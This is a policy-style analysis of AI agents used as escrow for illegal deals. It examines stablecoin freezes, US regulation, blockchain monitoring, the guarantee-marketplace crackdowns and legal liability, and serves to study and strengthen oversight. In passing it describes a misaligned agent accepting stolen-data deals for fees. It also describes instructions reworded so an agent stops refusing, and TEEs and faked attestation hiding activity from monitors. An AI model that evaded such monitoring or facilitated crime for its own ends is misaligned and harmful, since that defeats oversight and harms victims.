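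Payment protocols for agents don't necessarily add another check. Marino and Juels describe x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins for each request, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which a consortium of payment companies introduced. When an agent makes an x402 payment through Coinbase's wallet, the spending limits and screening come from the wallet rather than the protocol. AP2 has users sign a record of what their agent may buy. This record helps show that the operator authorised a payment, but it doesn't prevent payments that a criminal operator wants to make.

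### Freezing the tokens

A stablecoin issuer can stop a payment without controlling the wallet. The issuer's smart contract records how many tokens each address owns. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed US Treasury rule, explains that many issuers can bar an address from using the contract. The holder then can't transfer the tokens or redeem them for dollars. Some issuers can also "burn" tokens, which removes them from circulation, and issue the same number to a different address.

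*Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, says Tether may freeze its stablecoin, USDT, at the request of police, who often ask before any formal legal proceedings. Tether also freezes wallets on the US sanctions list, and sometimes acts on its own blockchain analysis. Unchained's *T3 Financial Crime Unit says it has frozen more than 450 million* reports that a joint unit of Tether, TRM Labs and the blockchain TRON has frozen money within 24 hours in some emergencies.

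Tether had frozen more than $4.4 billion by April 2026, including over $2.1 billion tied to US law enforcement, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing 344M in USDT* (2026). By November the total was above $7 billion, according to *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동* (채, 2026), an article on a Korean news site. Much of the increase may have come from one theft. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) describes the two issuers' response to an attack on a large cryptocurrency exchange that October.

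Tether reports its own totals for frozen funds, and the company benefits from looking cooperative. But *StableAML* (2026), a study of how to detect laundering, cites earlier research that found freezes of over $4 billion in USDT and more than $1 billion in USDC, so the scale is believable.

Most of this money probably came from cases much larger than a drug sale. Tether said in April that it had helped with more than 2,300 cases, which would average about $1.9 million each if they accounted for all $4.4 billion. That is nearly 150 times the $12,900 in the escrow example. Some cases may be much smaller than the average, and some freezes may not belong to a police case at all, but requests to freeze as little as $100 seem unlikely to be common.

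A marketplace's large size doesn't guarantee that its wallets will be frozen either. Robinson writes in a RUSI commentary that the guarantee marketplaces take all their payments in USDT. The UK sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026, yet Robinson still put its business at $35 million a day. Tether, which issues USDT, could evidently do much more than it has. Robinson wants governments to require issuers to identify and freeze the wallets of such marketplaces.

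### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, a US stablecoin law from July 2025, will require the issuers it regulates to be able to freeze their tokens when it takes effect on January 18, 2027. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that a US bank regulator completed its part of the rules in October. Those rules cover matters such as reserves and redemption, and leave money laundering and sanctions to separate rules.

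In April 2026, FinCEN and OFAC proposed a separate set of rules for stablecoin issuers. An issuer would have to be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions, even between two people who have no account with it. It would also have to obey lawful orders, such as a seizure warrant that names a particular wallet address. But it wouldn't have to decide for itself whether a payment broke the law, and the general anti-money-laundering duties wouldn't require it to monitor every payment between people who aren't its customers.

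The duties to report and identify people are narrower still. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains that issuers would have to report suspicious activity only when they dealt with a customer directly, because FinCEN thought the burden of wider reporting might outweigh the benefits. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that proposed identity checks would also cover only direct customers. The agencies considered checking every holder unfeasible.

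An AI escrow agent could routinely use a fully compliant stablecoin for drug deals, as long as no sanctions or court order applied to its address. Sanctions rules are stricter, because an issuer can be liable for serving a sanctioned person even if it had no reason to know the person was sanctioned. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it isn't clear how an issuer would recognise such a person if their wallet wasn't on a sanctions list.

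The proposed rules also can't take effect before late October 2027, because they were unfinished in late October 2026 and would start 12 months after the agencies issued the final version. They don't cover foreign issuers, and in April FinCEN and OFAC couldn't yet say which existing stablecoins would come under the Act. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that an August Treasury proposal would extend liability to exchanges but raises new questions about stablecoins issued abroad.

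### One payment from alert to outcome

In June 2025 the US Department of Justice filed a civil forfeiture action to claim more than $225.3 million in USDT, which it said came from investment fraud. According to FinCEN and OFAC, a laundering network had made hundreds of thousands of transactions to hide where the money came from and who owned it. Civil forfeiture comes late in a process that could also catch a much smaller escrow payment.

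Suppose a cannabis buyer pays $100 in USDT to an escrow agent, and the seller mails the parcel the next day. On the fifth day, investigators tracing the seller's other payments connect the agent's address to drug sales. They ask Tether to freeze the address, and Tether does so on the sixth day.

The parcel arrives on the ninth day and the agent approves the payment, but the transfer fails because the tokens are frozen. If the contract is supposed to refund the buyer after two weeks, the refund fails too. The investigators then get a seizure warrant, and Tether burns the frozen tokens and issues the same number to a government wallet. US courts regularly order issuers to do this.

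The government can then ask a court for permanent ownership of the $100. The seller has lost both the drugs and the payment. To contest the claim, the seller would have to explain to a judge what the money was for. In a fraud case the money may go back to the victims, but here the government would probably keep it. If the freeze had come before the seller mailed the drugs, the buyer would have lost the money instead.

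Escrow gives investigators more time to act than most criminal payments do. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* warns that an agent could spread money over dozens of addresses and several blockchains before a person noticed. But an escrow agent has to keep the money available until delivery. If an alert comes at a random moment in a two-week deal, a freeze that takes one day has about a 93% chance of happening before the deal ends, and a freeze that takes a week has a 50% chance. However, most small deals would never cause an alert.

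### Exchanges and the measure against Huione

Exchanges, which swap tokens for ordinary money, usually get involved after the deal is over. A regulated exchange identifies its customers, screens them against sanctions lists and reports suspicious activity. It can refuse to pay out the seller's proceeds and can give the police a name. These controls come too late to stop the crime, but they add to the risk of exposure that traders must weigh beforehand.

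The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for these checks, but countries apply them unevenly. FinCEN and OFAC note that some people trade stablecoins directly with each other or through foreign exchanges that are required to do few or none of these checks. They also quote a 2025 FATF report that cited estimates that most illicit activity on blockchains now uses stablecoins.

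Governments can also cut a whole business off from banks. In May 2025 FinCEN began the process of naming Huione Group, the Cambodian conglomerate behind the Huione marketplace, a "primary money laundering concern". It finalized the measure that October, which shut the group out of the US banking system. By then the marketplace had announced its closure, but Telegram had also banned thousands of its channels, so it's hard to tell how much the financial measure achieved.

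Many of the traders moved elsewhere. Robinson writes that Huione encouraged its merchants to go to Tudou, in which it owned a significant stake. A measure of this kind also has to name its target. FinCEN could name Huione Group, but it would have trouble naming an escrow agent whose operator nobody had identified.

### Which controls reach which escrow

| Control | Operator holds the keys | Company's custodial wallet | Smart contract holds the funds | Agent's keys inside a TEE |
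|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits and approved recipients | The operator can remove them | The company enforces them, but the operator sets them | The code restricts who gets paid, unless an administrator changes it | The program can enforce them, but the operator chooses the program |
| Co-signature, delay and human approval | Optional | Optional, unless the company insists | Only if the code requires them | Only if the program requires them |
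| Wallet company's screening | No | Before each payment | Only if someone uses a company's wallet to deal with the contract | Only if a wallet company runs the TEE |
| Issuer's freeze | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly for every deal in the contract | Yes |
| Exchange's checks | When someone cashes out | When someone cashes out | When someone cashes out | When someone cashes out |

The last two rows assume that the money is in a stablecoin with a freeze function and that the person cashing out uses an exchange that follows the rules. The issuer doesn't need the keys to freeze funds, so even if a TEE hides a key from everybody, including Tether, Tether can still make the USDT at that address unusable.

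### Whether money on a blockchain escapes control

Marino and Juels claim that nobody can freeze an agent's money. This is largely right for bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. They accept that exchanges and custodial wallets can act as control points, but point out that some exchanges enforce the rules badly. They also expect people to need exchanges less as stablecoins become easier to spend directly.

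That last trend would weaken the exchanges' control but could strengthen the issuers'. If a seller spends USDT without changing it into dollars, Tether can still freeze it.

Traders could use bitcoin instead, but its price changes cause particular trouble for escrow. Suppose a buyer puts $100 of bitcoin into escrow and the price rises 20% before the parcel arrives. A refund is now worth $120, so the buyer has a new reason to claim that the parcel was empty. If the price falls 20%, the seller gets only $80, which would halve the profit on the earlier job that cost the seller $60. Problems like these may be partly why the guarantee marketplaces have stayed with USDT despite the freezes.

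The reply to Marino and Juels is therefore strong for stablecoins, but a payment will be stopped only if somebody finds the address and decides to act. An AI escrow service with thousands of customers would give investigators many chances to find the address, while two traders who use an agent once might give them none. Freezes are a bigger obstacle to a regular AI escrow service than to a single illegal deal.

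Marino and Juels propose several ways to make agents with money safer:

- **Testing.** Developers would check whether an agent tends to do harm with cryptocurrency before giving it any, and whether it could learn to use cryptocurrency without being given access.
- **Guardrails.** These include spending limits, co-signatures (perhaps from other trusted AI agents), trial runs in a closed environment, reversible transactions, and kill switches for the smart contracts that agents write.
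- **Monitoring.** Wallet companies and exchanges would look for patterns that suggest an agent is making unauthorised or harmful payments.
- **Human approval.** Platforms that can already freeze money, such as stablecoin issuers, could ask for proof that a person approved an unusual payment, for instance through a biometric check on a phone.

Most of the guardrails work only if the operator cooperates, and some are poorly suited to escrow. For example, a seller who has shipped the goods wants a payment that nobody can reverse. A kill switch could stop an illegal payout, but it would also give whoever held it power over the traders' money. Criminals would therefore prefer a contract without one.

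Human approval could be more effective against a criminal operator if the issuer required it, because the operator couldn't turn it off. A biometric check might connect the payment to a real person, which would remove much of the appeal of an escrow service with no person the police could arrest. But the operator could pass the check, and it can't show that a deal is lawful. Lawful users would also have to accept the same checks.

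### Costs to lawful users

A freeze can affect people who have done nothing wrong. Daodu reports that some of the wallets that Tether and Circle targeted after the Binance attack didn't belong to hackers. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes that Circle's terms reserve the right to freeze USDC at "Blocked Addresses", and argues that this discretion raises questions of legitimacy for people who treat stablecoins as neutral money. If Tether freezes someone's savings before any court case, they may also have trouble finding out what they are accused of.

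Shared addresses make the problem worse. Suppose a lawful escrow agent keeps the money from 129 deals at one address, and each deal has an independent 0.1% chance of bringing in stolen money that leads to a freeze. The chance of at least one freeze is about 12% in a single two-week period, and a freeze would lock up every customer's money.

TRM Labs recommends that people review decisions to freeze assets instead of leaving them to software. Its caution is somewhat more credible because it sells tools for finding suspicious wallets and helps run the joint unit with Tether. But careful review takes time, and the issuers are under pressure to act faster. 채 reports that Tether, TRON and the analysis company Chainalysis have started a new task force that aims to block criminal money before anyone reports the crime.

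Identity checks and reporting duties also reduce lawful users' privacy. *Treasury Just Chose Crypto Privacy Over Surveillance* (Daodu, 2026) describes two proposed rules that FinCEN withdrew in October 2026. They would have made banks and exchanges report customers who kept their own wallets or used mixers, which pool and shuffle coins to make them harder to trace. For transactions linked to foreign mixers, the reports would have included wallet and internet addresses. In its notice on the mixer rule, FinCEN cited lawful users' right to transact privately. Regulated exchanges must still identify their customers, and FinCEN can still act against particular foreign mixers.

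Some people can't pass the checks. A refugee without a passport may be unable to open an account at an exchange. Some US sanctions cover almost all dealings with a country or region, so a translator who lives there might be unable to collect $100 for a lawful job.

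## Monitoring and disruption

Wallet companies and stablecoin issuers can stop a payment only after somebody notices it. An AI escrow service leaves traces in four places, and different organisations watch each.

| What leaves the trace | Who can watch it | What they can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments on a blockchain | Anyone, including police and tracing companies | Addresses, amounts and times | Names, and what the money was for |
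| Use of a company's AI model | The company | The conversation and the account details | Anything the operator does with a privately run model |
| The places where the service finds customers | The platform, and anyone who joins | Advertisements, usernames and complaints | Who is behind a username, and much of what people arrange privately |
| The servers it runs on | The hosting company, and police with a court order | Who rents the machine, when it runs and what it connects to | What happens inside a working trusted execution environment (TEE) |

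### Why escrow stands out on a blockchain

A direct payment between two people is one transaction among millions, but an escrow service takes deposits from many buyers and pays many sellers, so money from people with no other connection passes through the same few addresses. When the FBI closed the Silk Road drug market in October 2013, it seized 114,336 bitcoins. *Knowledge Discovery in Cryptocurrency Transactions* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that 89% of them came from 15 addresses at the end of a chain of escrow payments. This shows that the money was concentrated, but not that anyone could have identified those addresses before the FBI closed the site.

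Investigators have since identified the escrow addresses of markets that were still open. CertiK's *In-Depth Research on the Telegram Escrow Market* tracked 20 guarantee marketplaces operating in 2026. The security company started with the marketplaces' public deposit addresses, then followed the payments to find related ones. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* found that only four wallets consistently received Huione vendors' security deposits between 2021 and September 2024. Huione then switched to six wallets, one for each category of service.

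Payment patterns can also reveal who is behind a new marketplace. TRM Labs concluded that Huione was probably merging with Tudou, or operating through it, partly because vendors who moved between them kept the same wallet infrastructure. Tudou's own wallets were also arranged very much like Huione's.

A buyer and a seller can't agree on an escrow service unless both have heard of it and know where to send the money, so the service has to advertise, which makes it more conspicuous. An AI service would probably have to publish more than a human guarantor does. If it asks people to trust its code instead of its operator, they need the address of its smart contract and the fingerprint of its program, and investigators can read both. On a public blockchain, investigators can also search for other contracts with the same code.

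Escrow makes a service easy to find but gives its users some cover, at least until police obtain the service's internal records. TRM Labs explains that once money enters a marketplace's shared wallets, the visible trail often shows the marketplace moving funds, not the people behind each deal. Money is easier to trace when a vendor advertises their own outside address.

Tracing an individual payment often starts with a victim. Fox Business' *Pirro targets illicit Chinese-language marketplace accused of defrauding Americans* (2026) quotes a Secret Service agent whose team followed money through Xinbi after a Virginia resident reported losing $800,000. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025), which sought about $225 million in frozen stablecoins, connects the money to more than 430 suspected victims. A buyer who receives the cannabis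 they ordered has no loss to report, so investigators need another starting point, such as an advertisement. Liu and colleagues describe a study that matched advertisements for sex to particular Bitcoin payments, with 90% accuracy, to find human traffickers.

Tracing companies seem better at finding these services than at measuring them. The US Treasury says Xinbi has processed over $24 billion, while *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee* (Muncaster, 2026) reports one firm's estimate of more than $36 billion.

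### What an AI company can see

The company that supplies the model may be able to see what the payment is for, because the operator's instructions and the traders' evidence pass through its systems. AI companies look for abuse in this traffic and publish some of what they find. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Another user had built ransomware with Claude's help and sold it on forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic banned the accounts. In October 2025, OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024.

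These reports are good evidence that companies catch some serious criminals, but they don't show how many the companies miss. In the extortion case, the ban came after the thefts. In its report, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. A filter that reacted to any message resembling a scam could therefore flag more potential victims than criminals.

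Some escrow disputes would reveal more about the crime than others. A company could easily recognise a photograph of cannabis, but it would have almost no evidence if it saw only a tracking number and a question about delivery. It could also check the model's written reasoning for signs that the model has recognised a crime, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

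A company can't monitor an open-weight model that somebody runs privately, so investigators might have to recognise the escrow service from its payments alone. AI detection tools may not help much at first. Allen and colleagues found that methods for detecting fraudulent contracts and transactions work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. No case of AI escrow for illegal deals has been documented, so there are no confirmed examples to train on.

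AI companies are better placed to notice small-time traders who ask an ordinary assistant to settle one deal. Those traders don't advertise, and a single payment wouldn't form a pattern on a blockchain, so the company might be the only outsider who could notice them.

### Advertisements and servers

Criminal marketplaces are easy to observe because vendors who want business from strangers have to tell them what is for sale. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) profiles one vendor that advertised phishing and money laundering services on two guarantee marketplaces. This advertising allowed the researchers to study how the vendor dealt with competitors and adapted when conditions changed.

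Platforms can use the same visibility to remove accounts. During a "Disruption Week" that the US government announced in June 2026, companies interrupted millions of social media, email and internet accounts that scam groups in Southeast Asia had used, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results of U.S. & private industry ‘Disruption Week’* (2026). This count doesn't show how many groups had to stop work, because one group may control thousands of accounts.

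The servers can lead investigators to the operator. Fortune (2025) describes how Secret Service investigators traced a fake investment site. They looked up who had registered its domain name, when, and how they had paid. The payment led to another cryptocurrency wallet, and a brief lapse in the operator's precautions exposed an internet address. Police can also seize the sites. In April 2026, the Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced the seizure of 503 scam websites and a Telegram channel.

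A TEE would hide some of this evidence, so a hosting company might not be able to tell an escrow agent for drug deals from a payroll system. But somebody still has to rent the machine, so a TEE protects the traders' messages much better than it protects the operator's identity.

### The base-rate problem

Monitoring can flag far more lawful jobs than illicit ones, just as the oracle refused far more lawful requests than criminal ones. Suppose people use AI escrow for a million jobs a month, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are illicit. If a detector catches 90% of the illicit jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones, it flags 900 illicit jobs and 9,990 lawful ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

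If a person spent ten minutes on each flag, the reviews would take 1,815 hours a month, or about 11 full-time staff. A large company could afford that. Freezing the money automatically instead would affect 11 lawful customers for every criminal.

Catching more illicit jobs would hardly make the flags more reliable. If a detector caught all 1,000 but raised as many false alarms as before, only 9% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that figure to 47%, even if 100 illicit jobs still escaped. Adding a second check could also help. If it were as accurate as the original detector and made entirely independent mistakes, both would flag 810 illicit jobs and about 100 lawful ones, so 89% of the jobs flagged twice would be illicit. However, two similar AI models probably wouldn't make independent mistakes.

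Monitoring is much better suited to finding whole services that exist mainly for crime, such as an AI version of Xinbi, than to finding individual deals, such as an occasional drug sale on a lawful freelance platform. Suppose there are 10,000 escrow services, of which 20 exist mainly for crime. The same detector would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag about 100. Investigators could examine all of those by hand, and each correct flag could lead them to thousands of deals. In a service where 90% of the deals are illicit, the detector's flags on individual deals would be right 99.9% of the time.

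### Identifiers for agents

Identifiers could make it easier for investigators to rule out lawful agents, which are the majority. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving a running AI system an identifier that links to information about it, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. A related paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), combines identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring.

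In the example of a million jobs, suppose identified operators handle 95% of the lawful jobs and none of the illicit ones. If investigators ran the detector only on the remaining jobs, it would still raise 900 true alarms but only about 500 false ones, so 64% of its alarms would be correct.

That is an optimistic case, since criminals would have a reason to get identifiers too. If they used identified agents for half of their jobs, the detector would find only 450 illicit jobs, and fewer than half of its flags would be correct. Somebody would therefore have to verify the operators and keep checking some of the identified agents. ERC-8004 identities wouldn't be enough, because they can be transferred and so don't reliably show who currently runs an agent.

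Identifiers also reduce privacy. A lawful client may not want a public record of every agent they have hired. A system that let investigators look up the operator only with a court order would be less intrusive, but whoever held the records would become an attractive target for hackers.

### The crackdown on guarantee marketplaces

The best test of disruption so far began on May 13, 2025, when Telegram removed channels belonging to Xinbi and to Huione's marketplace, by then renamed Haowang. Less than two weeks earlier, the US Treasury had moved to cut Huione Group off from American banks. TRM Labs' estimates show that the early results differed from the later ones.

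| Marketplace | First weeks after the bans | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Haowang | Rose briefly, then settled at $30 million a day, half its 2024 peak | Fell by almost 100% |
| Tudou | Daily inflows rose nearly 70-fold | Fell by about 74%, then closed in early 2026 |
| Xinbi | Daily inflows rose by almost 90% | Nearly double the pre-ban level by late December 2025 |

Most customers of Haowang, formerly Huione Guarantee, moved to other Telegram marketplaces after it shut down. Batycka, in *Crypto darknet markets surge on Telegram after Huione Guarantee shutdown*, reports that the tracing company Elliptic saw activity surge on more than 30 of them, and that Tudou alone matched Huione's former volume. By January 2026 the whole trade was bigger than ever, according to an Elliptic analysis quoted on Schneier on Security.

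CertiK's figures show even faster growth but probably overstate it, because they cover only marketplaces that were still open in 2026, which leaves out Haowang and Tudou. Monthly deposits at the 20 marketplaces it counted rose from tens of millions of dollars for most of 2025 to about $2.4 billion that December. Much of the increase was probably old business moving from the marketplaces that had closed, and some may reflect which addresses CertiK found.

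Individual vendors moved as well. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) reports that Tajin Group, the vendor Recorded Future studied, worked on a marketplace called Dabai until April 2026 and reappeared on Xinbi around May. The marketplaces let a vendor use only one of them at a time, so Tajin closed its first shop before opening the second.

Telegram's ban on Xinbi was a poor test of whether bans work, because Telegram didn't keep it up. Xinbi returned under its old Telegram ID, while Huione couldn't recover its accounts. Telegram later told researchers that it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee marketplaces, according to Robinson's commentary for RUSI. Lawfare had published doubts in May 2025 that Telegram's cooperation would last. Huione had a 30% stake in Tudou, so some of the apparent displacement was Huione moving its vendors to a business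 it partly owned.

Marketplaces had more trouble when they tried to leave Telegram. Few of Huione's users followed it to another messaging app, ChatMe. Xinbi started promoting an app called SafeW as a precaution. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Guarantee* (2026) counted 18,557 subscribers to Xinbi's escrow service on SafeW in late January 2026, about 5% of the 346,156 on Telegram, although Xinbi had been promoting the new service for only a month and its users had no urgent need to switch. The move didn't hide the money either, because TRM Labs could still connect the wallets on the two platforms through their payments.

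Sanctions may have had some effect. CertiK estimated that deposits across the 20 marketplaces it studied fell by about 40% in April 2026, after the UK sanctioned Xinbi in late March. But it based this estimate on three weeks of data, and volumes had already been falling from their winter peak.

In September 2026, the United States went further and sanctioned Xinbi and the companies that developed SafeW and Xinbi's wallet app, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026). *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that a court authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels and that the government took $52.8 million from 52 wallets. Xinbi's main channel disappeared. More than 4,600 vendors had been using the marketplace the week before.

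The money equaled only about a day and a half of Xinbi's business, at Robinson's earlier estimate of $35 million a day. But $12 million of it came from two wallets Xinbi used to collect payments from vendors, and the administrators had to tell users that unlocking the frozen funds was much harder than they had expected. A guarantor that can't return people's money has lost its main selling point. Robinson, whose company helped with the seizures, told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch but would find it very hard.

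### What this means for a service that anyone can copy

Software is much easier to replace than a marketplace with thousands of vendors. CertiK expects criminal escrow to change from a service that a few platforms provide into a "replicable technical capability" that small teams can set up themselves. An AI escrow agent would fit that description, because if police seized one server, somebody else could start the same program on another within hours.

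But a new copy also needs customers, and attracting them may take far longer. Suppose police take 60 days to find and close each copy, and each replacement is useless until people trust it.

| Time a replacement needs to win back customers | Share of the time that a trusted service is running |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% |
| 30 days | 67% |
| 180 days | 25% |

These figures are invented, and several copies could run at once, but they show why the time needed to regain trust matters more than the time needed to copy the program. The guarantee marketplaces suggest that it is hard for many operators to be trusted at once. Robinson writes that dozens of identical marketplaces are ready to replace Xinbi, yet CertiK puts Xinbi's share of deposits above 90%. (CertiK's dollar totals don't match that percentage, but they also show Xinbi as by far the largest.) Users prefer a marketplace that already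 has many users and a history of settling disputes, and a new copy of an AI agent has neither.

Attestation is probably the strongest reason to think that AI escrow would recover from a crackdown faster than human guarantors have. If traders trust a particular program instead of its operator, they could check that a new copy has the same fingerprint and carry on as before. Xinbi's rivals can't offer anything similar because human administrators can't be copied. But traders would have to believe the attestation, and an operator with access to the machine may be able to fake it.

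Identical copies would also share weaknesses. Investigators who learned to recognise one copy's payments could look for the same pattern elsewhere, and a forgery that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest. The copies might also depend on the same suppliers. CertiK found that 99.9% of the money in its sample moved on a single blockchain, TRON. Robinson points out that the marketplaces all rely on Telegram and Tether. If the copies did too, pressure on those two companies would affect many copies at once, while closing the copies one by one could go on indefinitely.

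Such pressure would have little effect on two traders who set up a private copy for a single deal. But one of them would have to run the program, and the other would have to trust a copy that has never settled a deal for anyone else.

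## Who is legally answerable

Suppose someone steals 10,000 customer records from a shop and offers them for $1,000. A buyer pays into a smart contract. An AI agent examines a sample of the records, decides that they match the seller's description, and triggers payment to the seller. The agent's operator takes a $10 fee. A company supplied the agent's wallet, a developer supplied its language model, and a programmer published the contract's code for anyone to use.

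To convict any of them, a prosecutor usually has to prove a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to American criminal law and generative AI, explains that people who commit a crime themselves generally need only have known the facts that made it criminal. The standard is higher for people who help. Aiding and abetting requires a deliberate act to further the crime and a wish to see it succeed. Conspiracy requires knowingly joining an agreement and intending the crime to take place.

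| Party | What they did | What they probably knew | Offence that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | Sold and bought the records | That the records were stolen | The data offence itself, and conspiracy |
| Operator | Set up the agent, found customers and took a fee | Anything from nothing to everything | Aiding, conspiracy, money laundering or unlicensed money transmission |
| Wallet company | Signed the agent's transaction | An address and an amount | Probably none |
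| Model developer | Supplied the model that judged the sample | That criminals sometimes misuse its models, and perhaps what this sample contained | Probably none, unless it meant to help |
| Protocol author | Published the contract's code | That criminals might use it | Possibly unlicensed money transmission, if the author also ran a business around it |

The traders are the easy part, because using an AI doesn't make a buyer of stolen data any less guilty.

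Whether the operator is liable depends mostly on what they knew. If they advertised the agent on a hacking forum as escrow for stolen data, a jury could easily infer that they wanted the deals to succeed. If they set it up as escrow for freelance work and the traders described the stolen data as a marketing list, the operator probably committed no crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites the English rule that a helper must at least know the essential facts of the offence. An operator who told the agent never to ask what was for sale would fall between these two cases. American prosecutors could call this wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts.

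Money laundering is a less natural charge against the operator, because the buyer's $1,000 may have been clean until it paid for the data. The American offence of unlicensed money transmission may fit better, since it covers money intended for a crime as well as the proceeds of one. But the operator could argue that the contract held the money and the agent only gave a verdict.

The model developer may have seen the stolen records pass through its systems, but knowing about a crime isn't the same as intending to help. Just Security contrasts two American cases. Staff at Backpage, a website for prostitution advertisements, edited the advertisements to disguise them and coached customers on getting past the site's rules. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but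 it treated the pharmacies like its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

A developer that treated the escrow agent like any other customer would resemble FedEx. If its staff helped the operator reword the agent's instructions so that the agent stopped refusing, it would look more like Backpage. Ignoring warnings also carries some legal risk. A California jury convicted a woman of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and she had been repeatedly advised to muzzle the dogs. According to Just Security, an AI developer could face charges for ignoring similarly specific warnings of serious harm, though the theft of customer records is much less serious than a death.

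English courts are also reluctant to punish people for failing to act. One exception involved a car passenger who could have controlled the driver, but Krook doesn't think an AI developer is in a comparable position when a user gives instructions. That seems right for a developer who has released an open-weight model and can't recall it, but less convincing for a company that runs the model on its own servers and can close the operator's account.

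### Why the agent cannot be guilty

The agent is the only participant that cannot be charged, even though it made the decision. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current law treats AI as property. Software can carry out the physical part of an offence, such as getting into a protected computer, but in law it has no mind and so cannot have criminal intent. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the records were stolen, the note would not make the agent guilty, but it would be evidence in court of what the operator could have found out.

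Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, mentions an AI agent that bought illegal goods online in 2015 and argues that criminologists should stop treating AI agents only as tools. That approach may be a good way to study crime, but it doesn't identify anyone a prosecutor could charge.

Krook rejects giving AI agents a legal status similar to that of companies, which courts can convict even though they aren't human. The main reason is that nobody knows how to punish an agent. If a platform bans one, its user can start another, and punishing the whole model would also penalise copies that had no part in the offence.

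Krook argues that a crime can therefore leave no one responsible. The paper is about AI agents that hire people for errands, as an escrow agent might pay someone to inspect a parcel. The table applies the paper's five scenarios to escrow.

| Krook's scenario | Escrow version | Who could be guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | The operator wants lawful business, but the agent accepts stolen data to earn more fees | Hired helpers who knew |
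| Criminal user | The operator tells the agent to settle deals in stolen data | The operator, helpers who knew, and possibly a negligent developer |
| Unknown user | Nobody can identify the operator | Helpers who knew |
| Group of users | Several people give the agent instructions, and nobody is in charge | Each person who intended the crime, and helpers who knew |
| Several agents | One agent recruits others, and each handles part of the deal | An operator who intended the crime, and helpers who knew |

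Krook considers the liability of four parties in each scenario (the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helper), which gives 20 outcomes. Only one outcome is clear liability, and it falls on the criminal user. Ten depend on what a person knew or intended, or on negligence, and in the other nine the party isn't liable.

Those numbers overstate the gap. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, counted once for each scenario, and the count gives rare and common situations equal weight. Escrow also always involves a buyer and a seller. A misaligned agent can start a pyramid scheme that no human wanted, but when it settles a sale of stolen data, at least one of those two people normally knows what is for sale. It is still possible that no one is legally answerable for running the service.

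Another gap could open when an agent goes further than its operator planned, for example by moving from stolen data to blackmail. Krook suggests the operator would be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they had foreseen it as possible. English law has required more than foresight since the UK Supreme Court decided *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intent, and a jury must still find the intent.

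### Operators who profit and know

One reply to Krook is that most escrow services have an operator who takes a fee and knows what the customers are doing. XSS, for example, had an administrator whom the police could detain. An AI service would also need customers, and advertisements that attract criminals would be good evidence of the operator's intent.

Hiding doesn't always protect an operator. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bitcoin Fog Operator Convicted of Money Laundering Conspiracy*, Roman Sterlingov ran a service that had laundered $400 million in cryptocurrency since 2011. The service ran for years before anyone stopped it, but he was eventually convicted. He appealed, partly over whether investigators had really linked him to the service. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in September 2026 the appeals court found the forensic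 evidence reliable enough and upheld the conviction.

Using software as a go-between doesn't do much to protect the operator from liability either. Krook recounts an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. An operator who deliberately uses an agent to settle criminal deals is in much the same position.

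Intent is harder to prove when the operator says little and leaves everything to the agent. Mukherjee and Chang propose inferring human fault from how the system works. They would treat an agent's goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as one for foresight, and its safety features as a measure of how much care people took. They would then use a causal diagram to connect the agent's behaviour to the choices of its developer, operator and users. They compare this with Roman law, which held masters liable for business their slaves conducted, without treating the slaves as legal persons.

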